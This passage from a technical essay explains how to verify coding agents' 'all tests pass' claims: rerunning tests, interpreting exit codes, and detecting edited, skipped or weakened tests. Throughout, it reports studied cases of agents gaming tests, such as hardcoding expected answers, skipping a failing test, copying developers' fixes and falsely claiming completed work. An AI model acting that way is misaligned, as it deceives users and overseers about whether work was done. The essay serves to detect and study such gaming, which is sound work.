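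Many reports will still be vague, and someone has to decide how generously to read them. If "all tests pass" counts as true whenever some tests passed at some point, an agent does best by never saying which tests passed or when. But a strict reading would count ordinary usage as false. Developers say "all tests pass" in projects with a dozen permanently skipped tests and a few that need a server, and their colleagues understand them. On a machine without the database server, every report about the example project would be false if read literally, even one from an agent that had fixed the bug perfectly, so the user would learn nothing about the agent.

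Most of this conflict goes away if the checker is generous about which tests the sentence covers but strict about which version of the code they pass on. People routinely leave the set of tests to context, but a developer who says the tests pass means they pass with the latest change included. By this standard the report in the example is false, since N fails even within the parser folder. Without the last edit, the report would be true but misleading, because it doesn't mention that the agent had disabled one of the tests for the bug.

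*AgentSWE* does not count a failure on hidden cases against a report that covers only the agent's own development testing. But it faulted a report in which the model Qwen3.6 called its web-research program complete and validated, with all citations working, one round after a judge had found no matching citations.

Judgements about wording are also unstable. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* confirmed one case of overclaiming on a first pass through the agents' closing messages, then reversed the decision on a later reading. It is fairer to define the phrase before the work starts, so that the agent has the definition its claim will be checked against. A line in AGENTS.md could define "all tests pass" to mean that the agent ran the project's test command after its last edit, with no new skips and no failures except those already present in the starting version.

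## How is a rerun carried out and its result read?

Once a checker knows which tests a claim covers, rerunning them takes only a few commands, which a script can issue. Reading the result is harder, because a run that tested almost nothing can end with the same message and exit code as one that tested everything.

### Fixing the files

The checker first records which files it will test. Most projects use Git, a program that stores successive versions of the code and labels each stored version, or commit, with a digest. A commit covers only the files that someone has added to Git. If the agent in the example project had moved part of the parser into a new file without adding it, the file would be available to the tests on the agent's machine, but a checker that copied the last commit would be missing that code. Computing a digest for every file in the project folder, including those not added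 to Git, and then a single digest of the whole list is safer.

Computing a digest of the starting version as well lets the checker compare the two versions before running any tests. Jarmak relays a practitioner's account of an agent that resumed a job with a nearly completed task list and a folder without pending edits. The earlier attempt had changed nothing. The resumed agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, again without changing a file, so the digests of the starting and final versions would have been identical.

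The checker then copies the files into a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own file system and installed programs, which the agent cannot access. Programs the agent left running and packages it installed by hand are not carried over. The new environment can itself cause failures, so the checker has to run the starting version in an identical container. If the agent changed any test files, the checker also prepares a copy with the original test files.

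### Listing and running the tests

Before running any tests, the checker lists the ones the runner can find. In pytest, `--collect-only` prints this list without executing the tests. For the example project, both versions should list the same 1,200 names, since a skipped test such as B still appears. The checker takes its expected number from the starting version, because a deleted test would lower the final version's count and go unnoticed if that count were the standard.

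Then the checker runs the tests with a time limit and saves the exit code, the full output and a file with one entry per test. With the `--junitxml` option, pytest writes this file in a format other programs can read. Each entry gives the test's name and result, with the reason for any failure or skip.

Saving only the printed output and extracting the results from it later can introduce errors. SWE-bench's original scoring program did this, and *UTBoost* (2025) found that it had misread many of the logs, even though the tests had run properly. In one Django log, it treated the message "Tests altering of the primary key." as the name of a test, and it read 55 of that task's tests incorrectly. With a corrected program, the study found 64 faulty patches that had counted as passes in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of the tasks, and 79 in SWE-bench Verified. The two selections overlap, as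 *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, so the figures don't add up to 143 separate errors.

### What an exit code can establish

Of pytest's seven exit codes, only two describe a normal run in which tests passed or failed.

| Exit code | Meaning | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tests that pytest found passed | Confirmed, if no expected test is missing or newly skipped |
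| 1 | Some tests failed | Depends on which tests failed |
| 2 | Something interrupted the run | Undetermined, unless a test within the claim had already failed |
| 3 | pytest itself had an internal error | The same as for 2 |
| 4 | The command was wrong | Undetermined until the checker corrects the command |
| 5 | pytest found no tests | Undetermined |
| 6 | There were more warnings than the set maximum | Depends on the results of the individual tests |

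pytest returns code 2 when a user presses a key to stop the run, and also when errors during the search for tests abort it, for example because a test file tries to load a function that no longer exists. The list of codes can also change. An older edition of the pytest documentation has only the first six, so a script written from it would not recognise the seventh. A checker should treat any code it doesn't recognise as undetermined until someone has looked at the results. This includes codes that don't come from pytest, such as the 143 of a process that received a signal to stop.

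Other runners have their own conventions and occasionally their own bugs. Gao reproduced a known bug in Catch2, a C++ testing tool. A test program that hit an unexpected error correctly exited with code 1, but it exited with 0 when the user turned on an option to print successful assertions as well as failed ones.

Even a correct count of zero failures means only that none of the tests that ran failed. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a program that was supposed to block a software release if any check failed. One of the databases that the checks relied on had not been set up, so every check that used it ended in an error and produced no result. The program counted failures only among the checks that had a result, found none and printed PASS. One part of it had run 0 of its 2 checks and another 6 of its 8. The run took only 48 seconds because so much of the work was skipped. This went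 on for about two weeks.

The repair compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and added a third result, "unable to determine", which also blocks the release. The next build failed on the same six of eight checks. Outsiders can't inspect the private system Jeon describes, but the logic is easy to reproduce. A checker in the example project would be using the same rule as Jeon's system before the repair if it dropped the six database tests because they couldn't run and reported zero failures among the rest.

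*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a similar case in which the output was missing. A release test stored the tested program's exit code but never checked it. The test only required every item in one section of the output to be on a list of expected items. When the program crashed, it printed nothing, so there were no unexpected items and the test passed. *Bounded Loops* also describes a data type check that had never run, because the step before it failed and ended the job.

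Nobody knows how common such false successes are. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) cites a study of 142,387 automated jobs in 81 industrial projects, which found that people reran 11% of the jobs marked successful. They may have doubted the result or had other reasons, so 11% is an upper limit on how often they reran a successful job out of doubt.

### Comparing the two versions

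After collecting complete results for both versions, the checker matches the tests by name. In the example project, 1,197 of the 1,200 tests have the same result in both versions, so the checker only needs to look at the three that changed.

| Test | Starting version | Final version | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | passes | repaired |
| B | fails | skipped | no result on the final version; fails with the original test file |
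| N | passes | fails | regression |

A renamed test shows up in this comparison as one missing test and one new one, and somebody has to decide whether they are the same. The checker should also compare the reasons for failures that occur in both versions. If a database test fails both times because it can't reach the server, nothing has changed. If it reaches the server in the second run but gets a wrong answer, the reason for the failure has changed, even though both results are recorded as "fails".

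One genuine failure among the tests that the claim covers refutes it, even if the run stopped halfway, but the checker needs a result for every covered test to confirm it. Suppose the time limit ends the example run after 600 tests. The claim is refuted if N is among them and has failed, but the verdict is undetermined if all 600 have passed.

A script should apply this rule, even where a language model does the rest of the checking. In one of Gao's experiments, the model Qwen3 received records of test runs and had to report the facts and reach a verdict. In one condition, it got the facts right in 40 of 50 responses and reached the right verdict in 32 of those. In the other eight, it wrongly declined to decide.

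### When the verdict is undetermined

A checker can learn very little about the code from a timeout or a crash before the first test. The machine may have been overloaded, or the checker may have mistyped the command. Calling the claim refuted would blame the agent for a test that never ran. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) handled a similar problem in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, where agents restore software that no longer works and rebuild engineering programs from a specification. They separately counted the 37 of 215 runs that ended in connection or quota errors. Scoring these as failures would have lowered the models' results for reasons unrelated to their work.

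Jeon's program stops the release when the result is "unable to determine", whereas Jarmak writes that the right response is to repeat the check rather than reject the work. These approaches are compatible, since the change should wait in either case. But the agent should not be recorded as having made a false claim unless a later run shows that it did.

The difficult case is a crash that the agent's own edit caused. Gao found one in a Django task about `call_command`, a function that starts Django's commands. An agent built on the model Devstral edited the function to use a name that the file never imported. Django's test runner calls the same function during setup, so it crashed before reaching either of the two requested test suites. The agent claimed a fix anyway. Three attempts by a Qwen model on the same task also stopped the runner from starting, but the model didn't claim success in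 any of them.

Gao recorded all these results as unknown rather than failed, and then tried to find out what the tests would have shown without the crash. He let the runner start with the original function and put the agent's version back before the tests began. With each of the four edits, both checks now ran and failed. These failures are evidence about the edited function, but they come from a modified program. Gao also constructed a fault that affects only the start-up. It passed under the same treatment, although without the swap the program couldn't have run a single test. A pass obtained this way therefore can't confirm the agent's claim.

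Most checkers can use a simpler method. If the starting version runs normally in the same container and the final version repeatedly crashes at start-up, the agent's changes are almost certainly the cause. The argument for keeping "undetermined" is that no assertion was ever evaluated, though someone could fairly object that tests that can't start don't pass, so the claim is refuted. The checker should first report that the tests no longer start with these changes, since the user most needs to know that. An "undetermined" result gives the agent no advantage under Gao's own standard for a successful repair, because neither an unknown result nor a failed one meets it.

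### Which operation produced the pass

Gao's flush example shows the opposite problem, in which a test runs to the end but passes for the wrong reason. The Qwen repair left the explicit flush command ineffective, but the official test still passed because ordinary writes also caused flushes.

Gao first traced where the flushes came from without changing the test. With Django's official fix and with Devstral's repairs, one flush came from the line containing the explicit command. With the Qwen repair, both recorded flushes came from the writes instead. Gao then changed the test to clear the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit command. The Qwen repair failed this version, and the others passed.

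The trace also contradicted one of Gao's predictions. The correct repairs produced an unexpected second flush, apparently when Python cleaned up the output object at the end. Because of this flush, the official test, which was written for the flush command, still passed on those repairs after Gao removed the explicit flush from it.

Gao describes a piece of test evidence with five items: the digest of the code, the check selected, the phase the run reached, the operation concerned, and the evidence observed. For the two Django cases, these items would look roughly like this:

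| Item | `call_command` edit | Flush repair |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | digest of the agent's final files | digest of the agent's final files |
| Check | two requested test suites | the official flush test |
| Phase | start-up, before any test | the test itself |
| Operation | `call_command`, called by the runner | write |
| Observed evidence | a crash | a flush reached the output |

Reporting the first case only as "fail" would be misleading, because the phase shows that the crash was not a test result. Reporting the second only as "pass" would also mislead, because the operation shows that the flush came from the wrong command.

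These cases don't show how often either problem occurs. Gao used two fairly small models and studied 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks picked because they were likely to involve such dependencies. Several of the other faulty repairs in the study already failed the project's existing tests. For an ordinary rerun, it makes sense to have a script record the first three items for every test, since this takes almost no effort. Working out which operation produced a pass takes tracing or careful reading, but it is worth doing for the few tests that decide whether the task is finished, such as A in the example project.

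### Faulty checkers

*Who Verifies the Builder?* shows that a single defect in the checking software can cause many wrong refutations. A coding agent wrote three small services, five times each, and language models then wrote independent tests for them. All 15 programs passed the study's visible and hidden tests, but across four ways of organising the independent testing, the independent tests blocked release in 42 of 60 decisions. The main cause was the defect described earlier, in which the software called every test function without arguments. Fixing it reduced the number of blocks to 20.

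An agent whose work was being tested pointed out that each failure was a TypeError, Python's error for arguments of the wrong kind or number, because the verifier's own test functions had received no arguments. The agent left its code unchanged. *Who Verifies the Builder?* concludes that checking software should reject evidence it can't execute instead of reporting it as a failure. A checker can do this by reading the reason for each failure. A false assertion is evidence about the program, while an error that occurs before the test calls the program usually comes from the test or its set-up.

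Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their benchmark's hidden grading programs. Of these, 24 rejected correct work (false negatives) and 2 accepted incorrect work (false positives). They had at first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases.

Agreement between models was one clue that a reference answer might be wrong. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which used a scale factor missing from the specification. Such agreement isn't proof, since in another case four programs gave the same area for a shape and the reference was right. The mismatch arose because the task had two conflicting ways of measuring area. The researchers also solved each case by the method that the specification prescribed, and found four tolerances too strict for that method to meet.

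The more serious of the two false positives was in a task to write a fluid flow simulator. The grader relied on an error figure that the submitted program reported about itself. A 134-line program with no simulation grid could set this figure to zero, copy formulas from the specification, and get full marks once the researchers had renamed one of its outputs.

These graders were purpose-built for unusual tasks, whereas a project's own test suite has normally had years of use to expose its faults. The ratio of 24 to 2 may also exaggerate how much more often graders are too strict than too lenient, because people are more likely to investigate a good program that got a bad mark than a bad program that got a good one.

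### Testing the checker first

Both studies suggest testing the checker on a version known to pass and one known to fail. In the example project, the starting version can serve as both if the developers have an earlier record of its results. The checker should get 1,180 passes, 8 failures and 12 skips, with A and B among the failures. If N also fails on this version, the fault lies in the checker's set-up or in the test, because the agent hadn't changed anything yet.

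The bad version has to be wrong in a relevant way. Liu and colleagues ran every task without an agent and confirmed that the untouched files failed. The fluid grader rejected those files but still accepted a program that simulated nothing, because a plausible fake is much harder to reject than an unfinished workspace. For a bug fix, the version with the bug is a good choice.

If a good version fails the tests, something is wrong, but the failure does not identify the cause. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, running a good version as a control led the software to count the affected tests as invalid, but it did not reveal that the software itself was at fault.

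Jeon adds a control that points the checker at an empty folder, where nothing can run. The checker should return "undetermined", and if it returns "confirmed", it has the same flaw as the release program. Jeon wrote 11 tests for the repaired rule and ran them on the old one. Six failed, all because the old rule accepted an empty set of results.

Finally, the checker keeps a record of every attempt, including the ones that crashed. The record contains the versions and environment that Jarmak ties each verdict to, along with an identifier for the attempt, the configuration, the times, the status, and a reference to the raw result. A repeated check gets a new identifier. Without a record of every attempt, a checker could run an unreliable test until it passed and save only the last result, and readers wouldn't know how many tries it took.

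Complete records also make mistakes easier to correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* could rescore all its evidence after the defect was found, without any new model output. This requires the checker to keep the files as well as the digest. Jeon cited the evidence for a draft by its commit digest, but the commit disappeared when someone rewrote the project's history.

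## How can a checker tell that tests were edited, skipped or weakened?

A rerun of the final version uses the test files as the agent left them. In the example project, the totals from that run include a thirteenth skipped test but don't show that it is test B. To find that out, the checker has to compare the agent's tests with those in the starting version.

### Comparing files, names and results

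The easiest method is to list every test file that differs between the two versions. The checker already has a digest of each file, so it only needs to look for digests that changed. In the example, the only file listed is the parser test file that contains B, and a line-by-line comparison shows a single added line, the skip mark.

The list has to cover more than the test files. In a pytest project, `conftest.py` usually holds set-up code that many tests share, and a configuration file can set which folders pytest searches and which options it applies to every run. Some projects also keep expected outputs in separate data files. Changing any of these files can alter what a test accepts without changing the test.

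File comparison detects every edit but doesn't distinguish bad edits from good ones. The tasks in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* called for new tests, so an alarm for every edit would have been useless. File comparison also misses code written to fit a test. If the agent had made the parser recognise the exact text in B and return the expected answer for that text alone, every test file would have been unchanged.

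A checker can compare the lists of tests that pytest finds to spot tests that someone deleted or renamed, and tests in a folder that pytest no longer searches. If a test runs on several inputs, pytest lists each input separately, so the comparison also reveals a missing input. It doesn't reveal the problem with B, which stays in the list.

B does appear when the checker compares skips by name. Totals are not enough here either, because removing an old skip can cancel out a new one. Taking the skips from the results is also safer than searching the files for skip marks, because some tests decide while running whether to skip, for example when a package is missing. These tests can stop testing anything without a change to their text.

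Assertions are harder to count. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, count an assertion as removed if its code no longer occurs in the test, so a rewritten assertion counts as one removal and one addition, even if the new one is stricter. They point out that such counts measure changes to the text, not whether a test became weaker. Their stronger sign is a test that had at least one check before the change and has none afterwards, because it can then fail only if the code crashes. Even this sign can mislead, since a developer may have moved the checks into a shared helper function.

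The table below applies these methods, and two that require running the tests, to the skip in the example and to three other ways the agent could have handled B.

| Alteration | Changed test files | List of tests | New skips | Removed assertions | Original tests on final code | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B marked as skipped | found | missed | found | missed | found | found if they cover the bug |
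| B deleted | found | found | missed | found | found | found if they cover the bug |
| B's assertion loosened | found | missed | missed | found, as a removal and an addition | found | found if they cover the bug |
| Parser written to recognise B's input | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | found if they use other inputs |

### Running the original tests on the final code

The checker can also restore the original test files and run them on the agent's code. Unlike comparing text, this shows whether an edit changed the result. In the example, it exposes B's failure. The checker should restore the shared set-up code, the configuration and the expected outputs along with the tests.

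Some training systems discard test edits automatically. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains coding agents on tasks like those in SWE-bench. The agent works in a container without the grading tests. After it finishes, the system resets the project's test files, adds the withheld tests, runs them and calculates the reward. The reset removes any edits the agent made to the test files, so the system doesn't need to detect an edit or judge why the agent made it.

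Restored tests can't detect code that recognises their inputs, as the last row of the table shows. They also don't show how the agent arrived at its solution. Before Du and colleagues added defences, their agents sometimes read the project's later history, which could contain the developers' own fix, and sometimes downloaded the fix. A copied fix is correct, so it passes the original tests and the claim that they pass is true, but the result no longer measures the agent's ability.

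### Hidden tests and model judges

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three ways of catching agents that game their tests. They gave 154 hard problems from programming contests to Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, an empty solution file, a script that ran the tests, and a file with the test cases and expected answers, and it could edit all of them. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten.

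The published percentages correspond to 14 cases of gaming in 462 runs. In 13 of them, the agent wrote expected answers into its program or had the program read them from the test file. In the other case, Gemini CLI edited the test script and removed its time limit.

In this experiment, a check for edited or deleted test files found only that last case and missed every program with copied answers. It also flagged five runs in which Gemini CLI had deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up. The final programs in all six flagged runs were correct.

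The hidden tests did better, flagging 14 programs that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these contained copied answers. Three used what Gabor and colleagues call heuristics, shortcuts that work for many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test. Of the six other programs with copied answers, three passed both sets of tests and three failed the visible tests. A checker who looks for gaming only among programs that pass the visible tests would miss the last three, but that wouldn't make a claim that the tests pass any less reliable.

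In the third method, a language model read the problem and the finished program. Across 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 raised three false alarms and missed two cases. Both misses involved a problem that had a wrong test case. GPT-5 had not received the test cases, so a program written to satisfy the wrong answer looked like an ordinary mistake. On problems with correct tests, GPT-5 missed no cases that the researchers knew of. Gabor and colleagues conclude that model judges work very well in clear cases and that hidden tests add little.

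That conclusion may not carry over to ordinary projects. A contest solution is one short file, so a judge can read all of it. Gabor and colleagues report that *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, found that judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had false alarms in 4.6% of cases on its longer tasks, compared with about 1% here. Some misses may also have gone uncounted, because people reviewed only the 27 runs that some detector had flagged and a sample of the rest. A model that reads an agent's code also reads its comments, which can influence the model's judgement. Hidden tests are less vulnerable to this.

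For an ordinary change, a judging model should at least receive the user's request, the changes to code and tests, and the test results before and after. It would easily catch the skip in the example, where a skip mark appears on a test for the bug the user asked the agent to fix. It is more useful when an edit is long and someone has to work out whether the new assertions still cover what the old ones did. Its answer should name specific lines so a person or a test run can check them.

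*EvilGenie* compares the three methods only on older models, from 2025. Its May 2026 revision added newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but dropped the hidden tests and relied on a single GPT-5 judge. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones gamed the tests less often, but Gabor and colleagues can't rule out that the gaming now happens on harder problems than theirs.

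Hidden tests are written before their writers see the submission, a weakness that newer models don't fix. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead creates new tests for each submission after reading it. One language model breaks the task into requirements, looks for any that the submission may violate and writes a test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the developers' solution passes it and the submission fails it. Another model then discards tests that demand something the task never asked for. This process refuted 34.4% of 4,487 submissions that had passed their benchmarks' official tests.

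The figure includes honest oversights as well as gaming, and it relies on language models to decide what a task requires. But a well-chosen hidden test is the only method in the table that would have caught some of the cases. In one, the official test required one compressed file to be smaller than another. The submitted program cut the file short to make it small enough, which made it unreadable. No test file had changed, and the original tests passed. A checker of everyday work can't copy the procedure exactly, because it has no correct solution to validate the new tests against.

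### Old and new tests against old and new code

When an agent has edited a test, a checker can run the old and new versions of the test against both the old and new versions of the code. The four results together often show what the edit did. An unedited test, such as A or N, needs only two runs, one on each version of the code.

| Old test, old code | Old test, new code | Edited test, old code | Edited test, new code | Likely meaning |
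|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | skipped | skipped | The edit hides a failure (test B) |
| fails | fails | passes | passes | The edit alone produced the pass |
| fails | fails | fails | passes | The new code meets the edited requirement but not the original one |
| fails | passes | passes | passes | The repair works, but the edited test no longer detects the bug |
| passes | fails | fails | passes | Code and test changed together |
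| passes | fails | passes | passes | The edited test accepts both the old and the new behaviour |
| passes | passes | passes | passes | These runs show no effect |

If the edited test already passes on the old code, its pass on the new code is no evidence of a repair. For this reason, Yao and colleagues run the official tests on the old code to identify those that pass without any fix. If the agent had replaced B's exact comparison with a check that the result is not empty, the edited test would pass on the old code despite the bug. The old test may have been wrong, but then the agent should be able to point to a specification that contradicts the old test.

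The pattern in the third row is easier to mistake for a good repair. The agent's fix in the example is partial. If the agent had cut test B down to the part that now works, the edited test would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, as a proper test for a bug should. Only the old test's failure on the new code would show that the fix is incomplete.

The combination of pass, fail, fail, pass is the most ambiguous. A checker should see it when a user asks for different behaviour and the agent updates both the code and the test. But an agent that broke something by accident and rewrote the test to expect the broken result would produce the same four results. Suppose N requires the parser to keep spaces inside quotation marks, the agent's last edit makes the parser remove them, and the agent then changes N to expect text without spaces. The four results would be the same if the user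 had requested the change, so the checker has to read the request.

An edited test that accepts both the old and new behaviour is usually less precise than the original. That can be an improvement if the original depended on a detail nobody cares about, such as the order in which a program returns search results. Otherwise, someone probably loosened the test until the new code passed.

Sometimes the old test can't run on the new code, for instance because the agent renamed a function for a good reason. The checker can then copy the old test and change only the function's name. If the code has changed too much for that, the old test gives no result, and the checker should record it as undetermined rather than failed.

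### Mutation testing

Four passes may mean that the agent only tidied up the test, or that it weakened a test that had no fault to detect in either version of the code. Mutation testing can distinguish these cases. The checker adds small faults to working code, one at a time, and counts how many make the test fail.

Suppose a parser test passes in the text "3, 5, 8" and requires the result to be a list of the numbers 3, 5 and 8. The agent replaces this with a requirement that the list have three entries. Both versions pass on both versions of the code. The checker now plants six faults:

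| Planted fault | Original test | Edited test |
|---|---|---|
| The parser drops the last entry | notices | notices |
| It reverses the order | notices | misses |
| It returns the entries as text, not numbers | notices | misses |
| It adds 1 to every number | notices | misses |
| It expects semicolons, and crashes on this text | notices | notices |
| It crashes if the text is empty | misses | misses |

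Both versions of the test use the same non-empty input. The original detects five of the six faults and the edited version detects two, so the edit weakened the test. The original still misses one fault because even a good test misses some.

Comparing the two counts is more informative than looking at either alone, because some planted changes have no effect on what the program does. No test can detect those changes, so they lower both counts equally. The faults must be in code that the test covers, and both versions of the test must pass before the checker plants anything. B therefore can't be measured on the agent's final version, where the original test already fails.

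Weakening a test does not always weaken the suite. If another test in the parser folder checks the values in a list, it will fail on the three faults that the edited test misses, and the agent may only have removed a duplicate check. The checker can confirm this by running the rest of the folder against those three faults. Each planted fault requires another run, so it makes sense to use this method only for edited tests that are still unexplained after the four runs.

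### When an edit is legitimate

Restoring the original tests assumes that they are still right, which they may not be if the user asked for different behaviour. Suppose a parser ignores empty entries in a list, such as the one in "3,,8", and a test requires this. The user then asks for the parser to reject such lists. If an agent changes the code, updates the test and reports that all tests pass, its report is true. But a checker that automatically restores the old test will see it fail and wrongly mark the report as false.

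Du and colleagues can restore tests automatically because their tasks come with the developers' tests for the finished change. The developers' tests replace any old test that the change makes obsolete. But someone checking an ordinary request has only the old tests and the agent's edits to them.

Deleting some tests is also normal. Milanese and colleagues cite research on six Java programs, done before coding agents existed, which found that developers deleted newly failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. They also cite a benchmark on which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. A checker who looks only for edits can therefore overlook a test that the agent should have edited but didn't.

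Agents often justify editing a test by saying that it was wrong. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, a post by a software testing consultant, counted seven such announcements in a single build. He points out that the code may be wrong instead, that both may be wrong, or that the test may never have run the code it was meant to check. One of his tests was supposed to create a race condition, a fault that depends on two operations happening at nearly the same time, but the operations never raced. Zilberfeld is mainly describing tests that an agent had just generated. Correcting its own new test is ordinary work for an agent, but there is more reason to trust a test that has passed for years.

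To decide whether to accept an edited test, the checker should first look for a statement in the request or the project's documentation that requires the behaviour the old assertion forbids. The agent's own explanation is not enough. The edit should also be no wider than the request. If the user asked about empty entries, the edit should not remove an assertion about quotation marks from the same file. The new assertion should be as exact as the old one, which the checker can test with the four runs and, if necessary, with planted faults. A test for changed behaviour should normally fail on the old code.

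Reporting the edit and the reason for it counts in the agent's favour, because the user can then object. An unmentioned edit may be sound, but a report of "all tests pass" may lead the reader to assume that the tests haven't changed. If the agent was explicitly told to leave the tests alone, correcting a wrong test is disobedience, even if the correction is right. The agent should have reported the problem and left the test failing.

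By these criteria, the skip on B is unacceptable, because the user asked for the bug to be fixed, B tests for that bug, and nothing in the request makes B obsolete. A script can reject the skip on its own if it applies the rule that no test for the requested fix may be newly skipped.

A person has to decide whether a test change is acceptable when the request doesn't say which behaviour is right, when the specification contradicts the test, or when the agent claims that a long-standing test is faulty. These are questions about what the program should do, so someone responsible for it has to answer them. I would also have a person review changes to tests that protect payments, access rights or stored data, because the harm from a wrong decision there far outweighs a few minutes of reading. Until the person decides, the checker can report that the suite passes with the agent's tests and that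 one named test fails with the originals. It should leave the verdict on the claim undetermined, since refuting the claim could be unfair and confirming it could be unsafe.

### How often do agents alter tests?

Published figures range from under 1% to nearly 90%, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | "Edits test files", before defences | 2.4% to 19.4%, with no stated denominator |
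| Gabor and colleagues | Runs in which the agent edited or deleted the test script | 6 of 462 (1.3%) |
| *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* | Steps with any edit to a test file | 445 of 504 (88%) |
| *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* | Steps flagged for possible tampering | 45 of 504 (8.9%) |
| Milanese and colleagues | Modified tests that lost all their explicit checks | 0.79% with agents, 0.49% without |

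Du and colleagues list test-file edits as one way agents exploited the reward, with an incidence of 2.4% to 19.4%. They don't say what these are percentages of. They most likely mean rollouts, with the range covering different agents or stages of training, but the paper elsewhere describes another percentage from the same list as a share of tasks. It is also unclear whether an edit had to affect the result to count, so the total may include agents that added a useful test to an existing file. The figures show that edits were common enough to be worth blocking, but they don't support a claim such as "agents cheat in up to a fifth of attempts".

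*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* used a narrower screen, which flagged a step if the agent had removed assertion lines from an existing test file, added a skip mark, or produced a version that passed while the repository's original tests failed. It flagged 45 of the 504 steps, all for removed assertion lines, of which there were 101. No step met either of the other two criteria, so at least by this measure, no agent obtained a pass by altering tests that its code would otherwise have failed. Some of the removed lines may have been in tests that the agents had written in an earlier step.

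The tasks probably gave these agents little reason to tamper. The projects were small, the agents' solutions passed over 90% of the hidden tests on average, and an agent whose code works has no failing test to get rid of. The results in *EvilGenie* fit this explanation. Nine of its problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem. On these, the three agents copied expected answers in 22% to 44% of runs, compared with at most about 2% on the other 145. Nine problems are too few for exact rates, but the difference is large.

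*ImpossibleBench* changes tests so that they contradict the task description or each other. An agent that follows the description can't pass, so every pass is evidence of gaming. Gabor and colleagues report that, with full agent tools, GPT-5 gamed the tests in about 0% of the contest problems and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 5%. On the nine faulty problems in *EvilGenie*, the same two models copied answers in 44% and 33% of runs. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to copy an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is plainly wrong.

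Agents altered test cases much more often in *ImpossibleBench* than in *EvilGenie*, although they were told not to. In many of those cases, the agent corrected a test that was itself wrong. That violates the instruction, but a developer might well have wanted the correction, so even here a count of altered tests combines very different kinds of behaviour. *ImpossibleBench*'s design also misses agents that try to game the tests and fail.

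Milanese and colleagues compared agents with people, which none of these experiments does, using 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 contained traces of coding agents. Compared with other pull requests of the same size in the same project, those with traces added tests more often and modified or deleted existing ones less often. They removed or rewrote an assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, against 13.9% for the other pull requests, and added or rewrote one in 23.5%, against 19.6%.

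Tests that lost all their checks were rare in both groups, with 458 among the tests modified with agents and 1,658 among the others. The percentages in the table suggest that agents do this more often, but a few pull requests account for many of the cases. A statistical model that estimates the difference in a typical project strongly suggests that agents do it less often. In an estimated 22% of projects, however, agents removed all the checks more often than developers did. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often.

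Other features of the sample could hide a difference. It includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out weakened tests that reviewers caught. People worked on the changes alongside the agents, and some of the comparison group probably used agents that left no trace. The count also ignores tests that someone skipped or loosened without removing every check, so it would miss B and the list test with the three entries.

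Running the tests would be a better check than counting assertions. Milanese and colleagues built both versions of 3,619 of these pull requests and ran the old tests on the old code and the new tests on the new code to measure how much code the tests reach. Checking the edited tests would also require running the old tests on the new code and the new tests on the old code.

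## Why can the checker's run disagree with the agent's?

An agent can truthfully report that a test passed even if the checker runs the same test on the same files and it fails. Either the two machines differ in a way that affects the test, or the result depends partly on chance. A difference between machines usually produces the same failure every time, while a flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. Repeating a failed test a few times is therefore a good first step, although a test that rarely fails will look stable.

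Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, looked for both kinds of disagreement in the records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and uses test results to choose the best version. They reran 1,929 of its recorded evaluations six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. With four processors, 2 evaluations gave mixed results. Another 23 gave the opposite of the recorded result in all six runs. Seven of these followed a change to the benchmark's list of required tests, and nine came from tests that needed the internet. The researchers couldn't explain the other seven.

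### Differences between the machines

Package versions differ when the agent has installed something by hand or the checker's machine has downloaded a newer release. For example, a program that uses Python's `cgi` module works with Python 3.12 but crashes with 3.13, which no longer includes the module. *RepoRescue* (2026) collected 193 older Python projects that pass their tests in an environment from their own time but fail in a current one. The main cause was a change in how other packages work in 113 projects, and a module that Python had removed in 40.

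The operating system can affect whether a program finds a file. On a Mac, a program that asks for `Grammar.txt` will normally find a file called `grammar.txt`, but on Linux it normally won't, because Linux treats capital and small letters as different.

The number of processors matters when tests run in parallel. Two tests that write to the same temporary file cause no trouble on a machine that runs one test at a time, but they can overwrite each other's data on a machine that runs eight at once. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, saw a similar effect when they repeatedly ran the tests of Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. Qiskit's developers told the researchers that the study's set-up ran more tests in parallel than the project normally does, and unstable results became less common when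 the researchers reduced the number. Slow processors made little difference in the study by Ding and colleagues, where cutting the processing power to a sixteenth changed the majority result only for the 2 evaluations that were already unstable.

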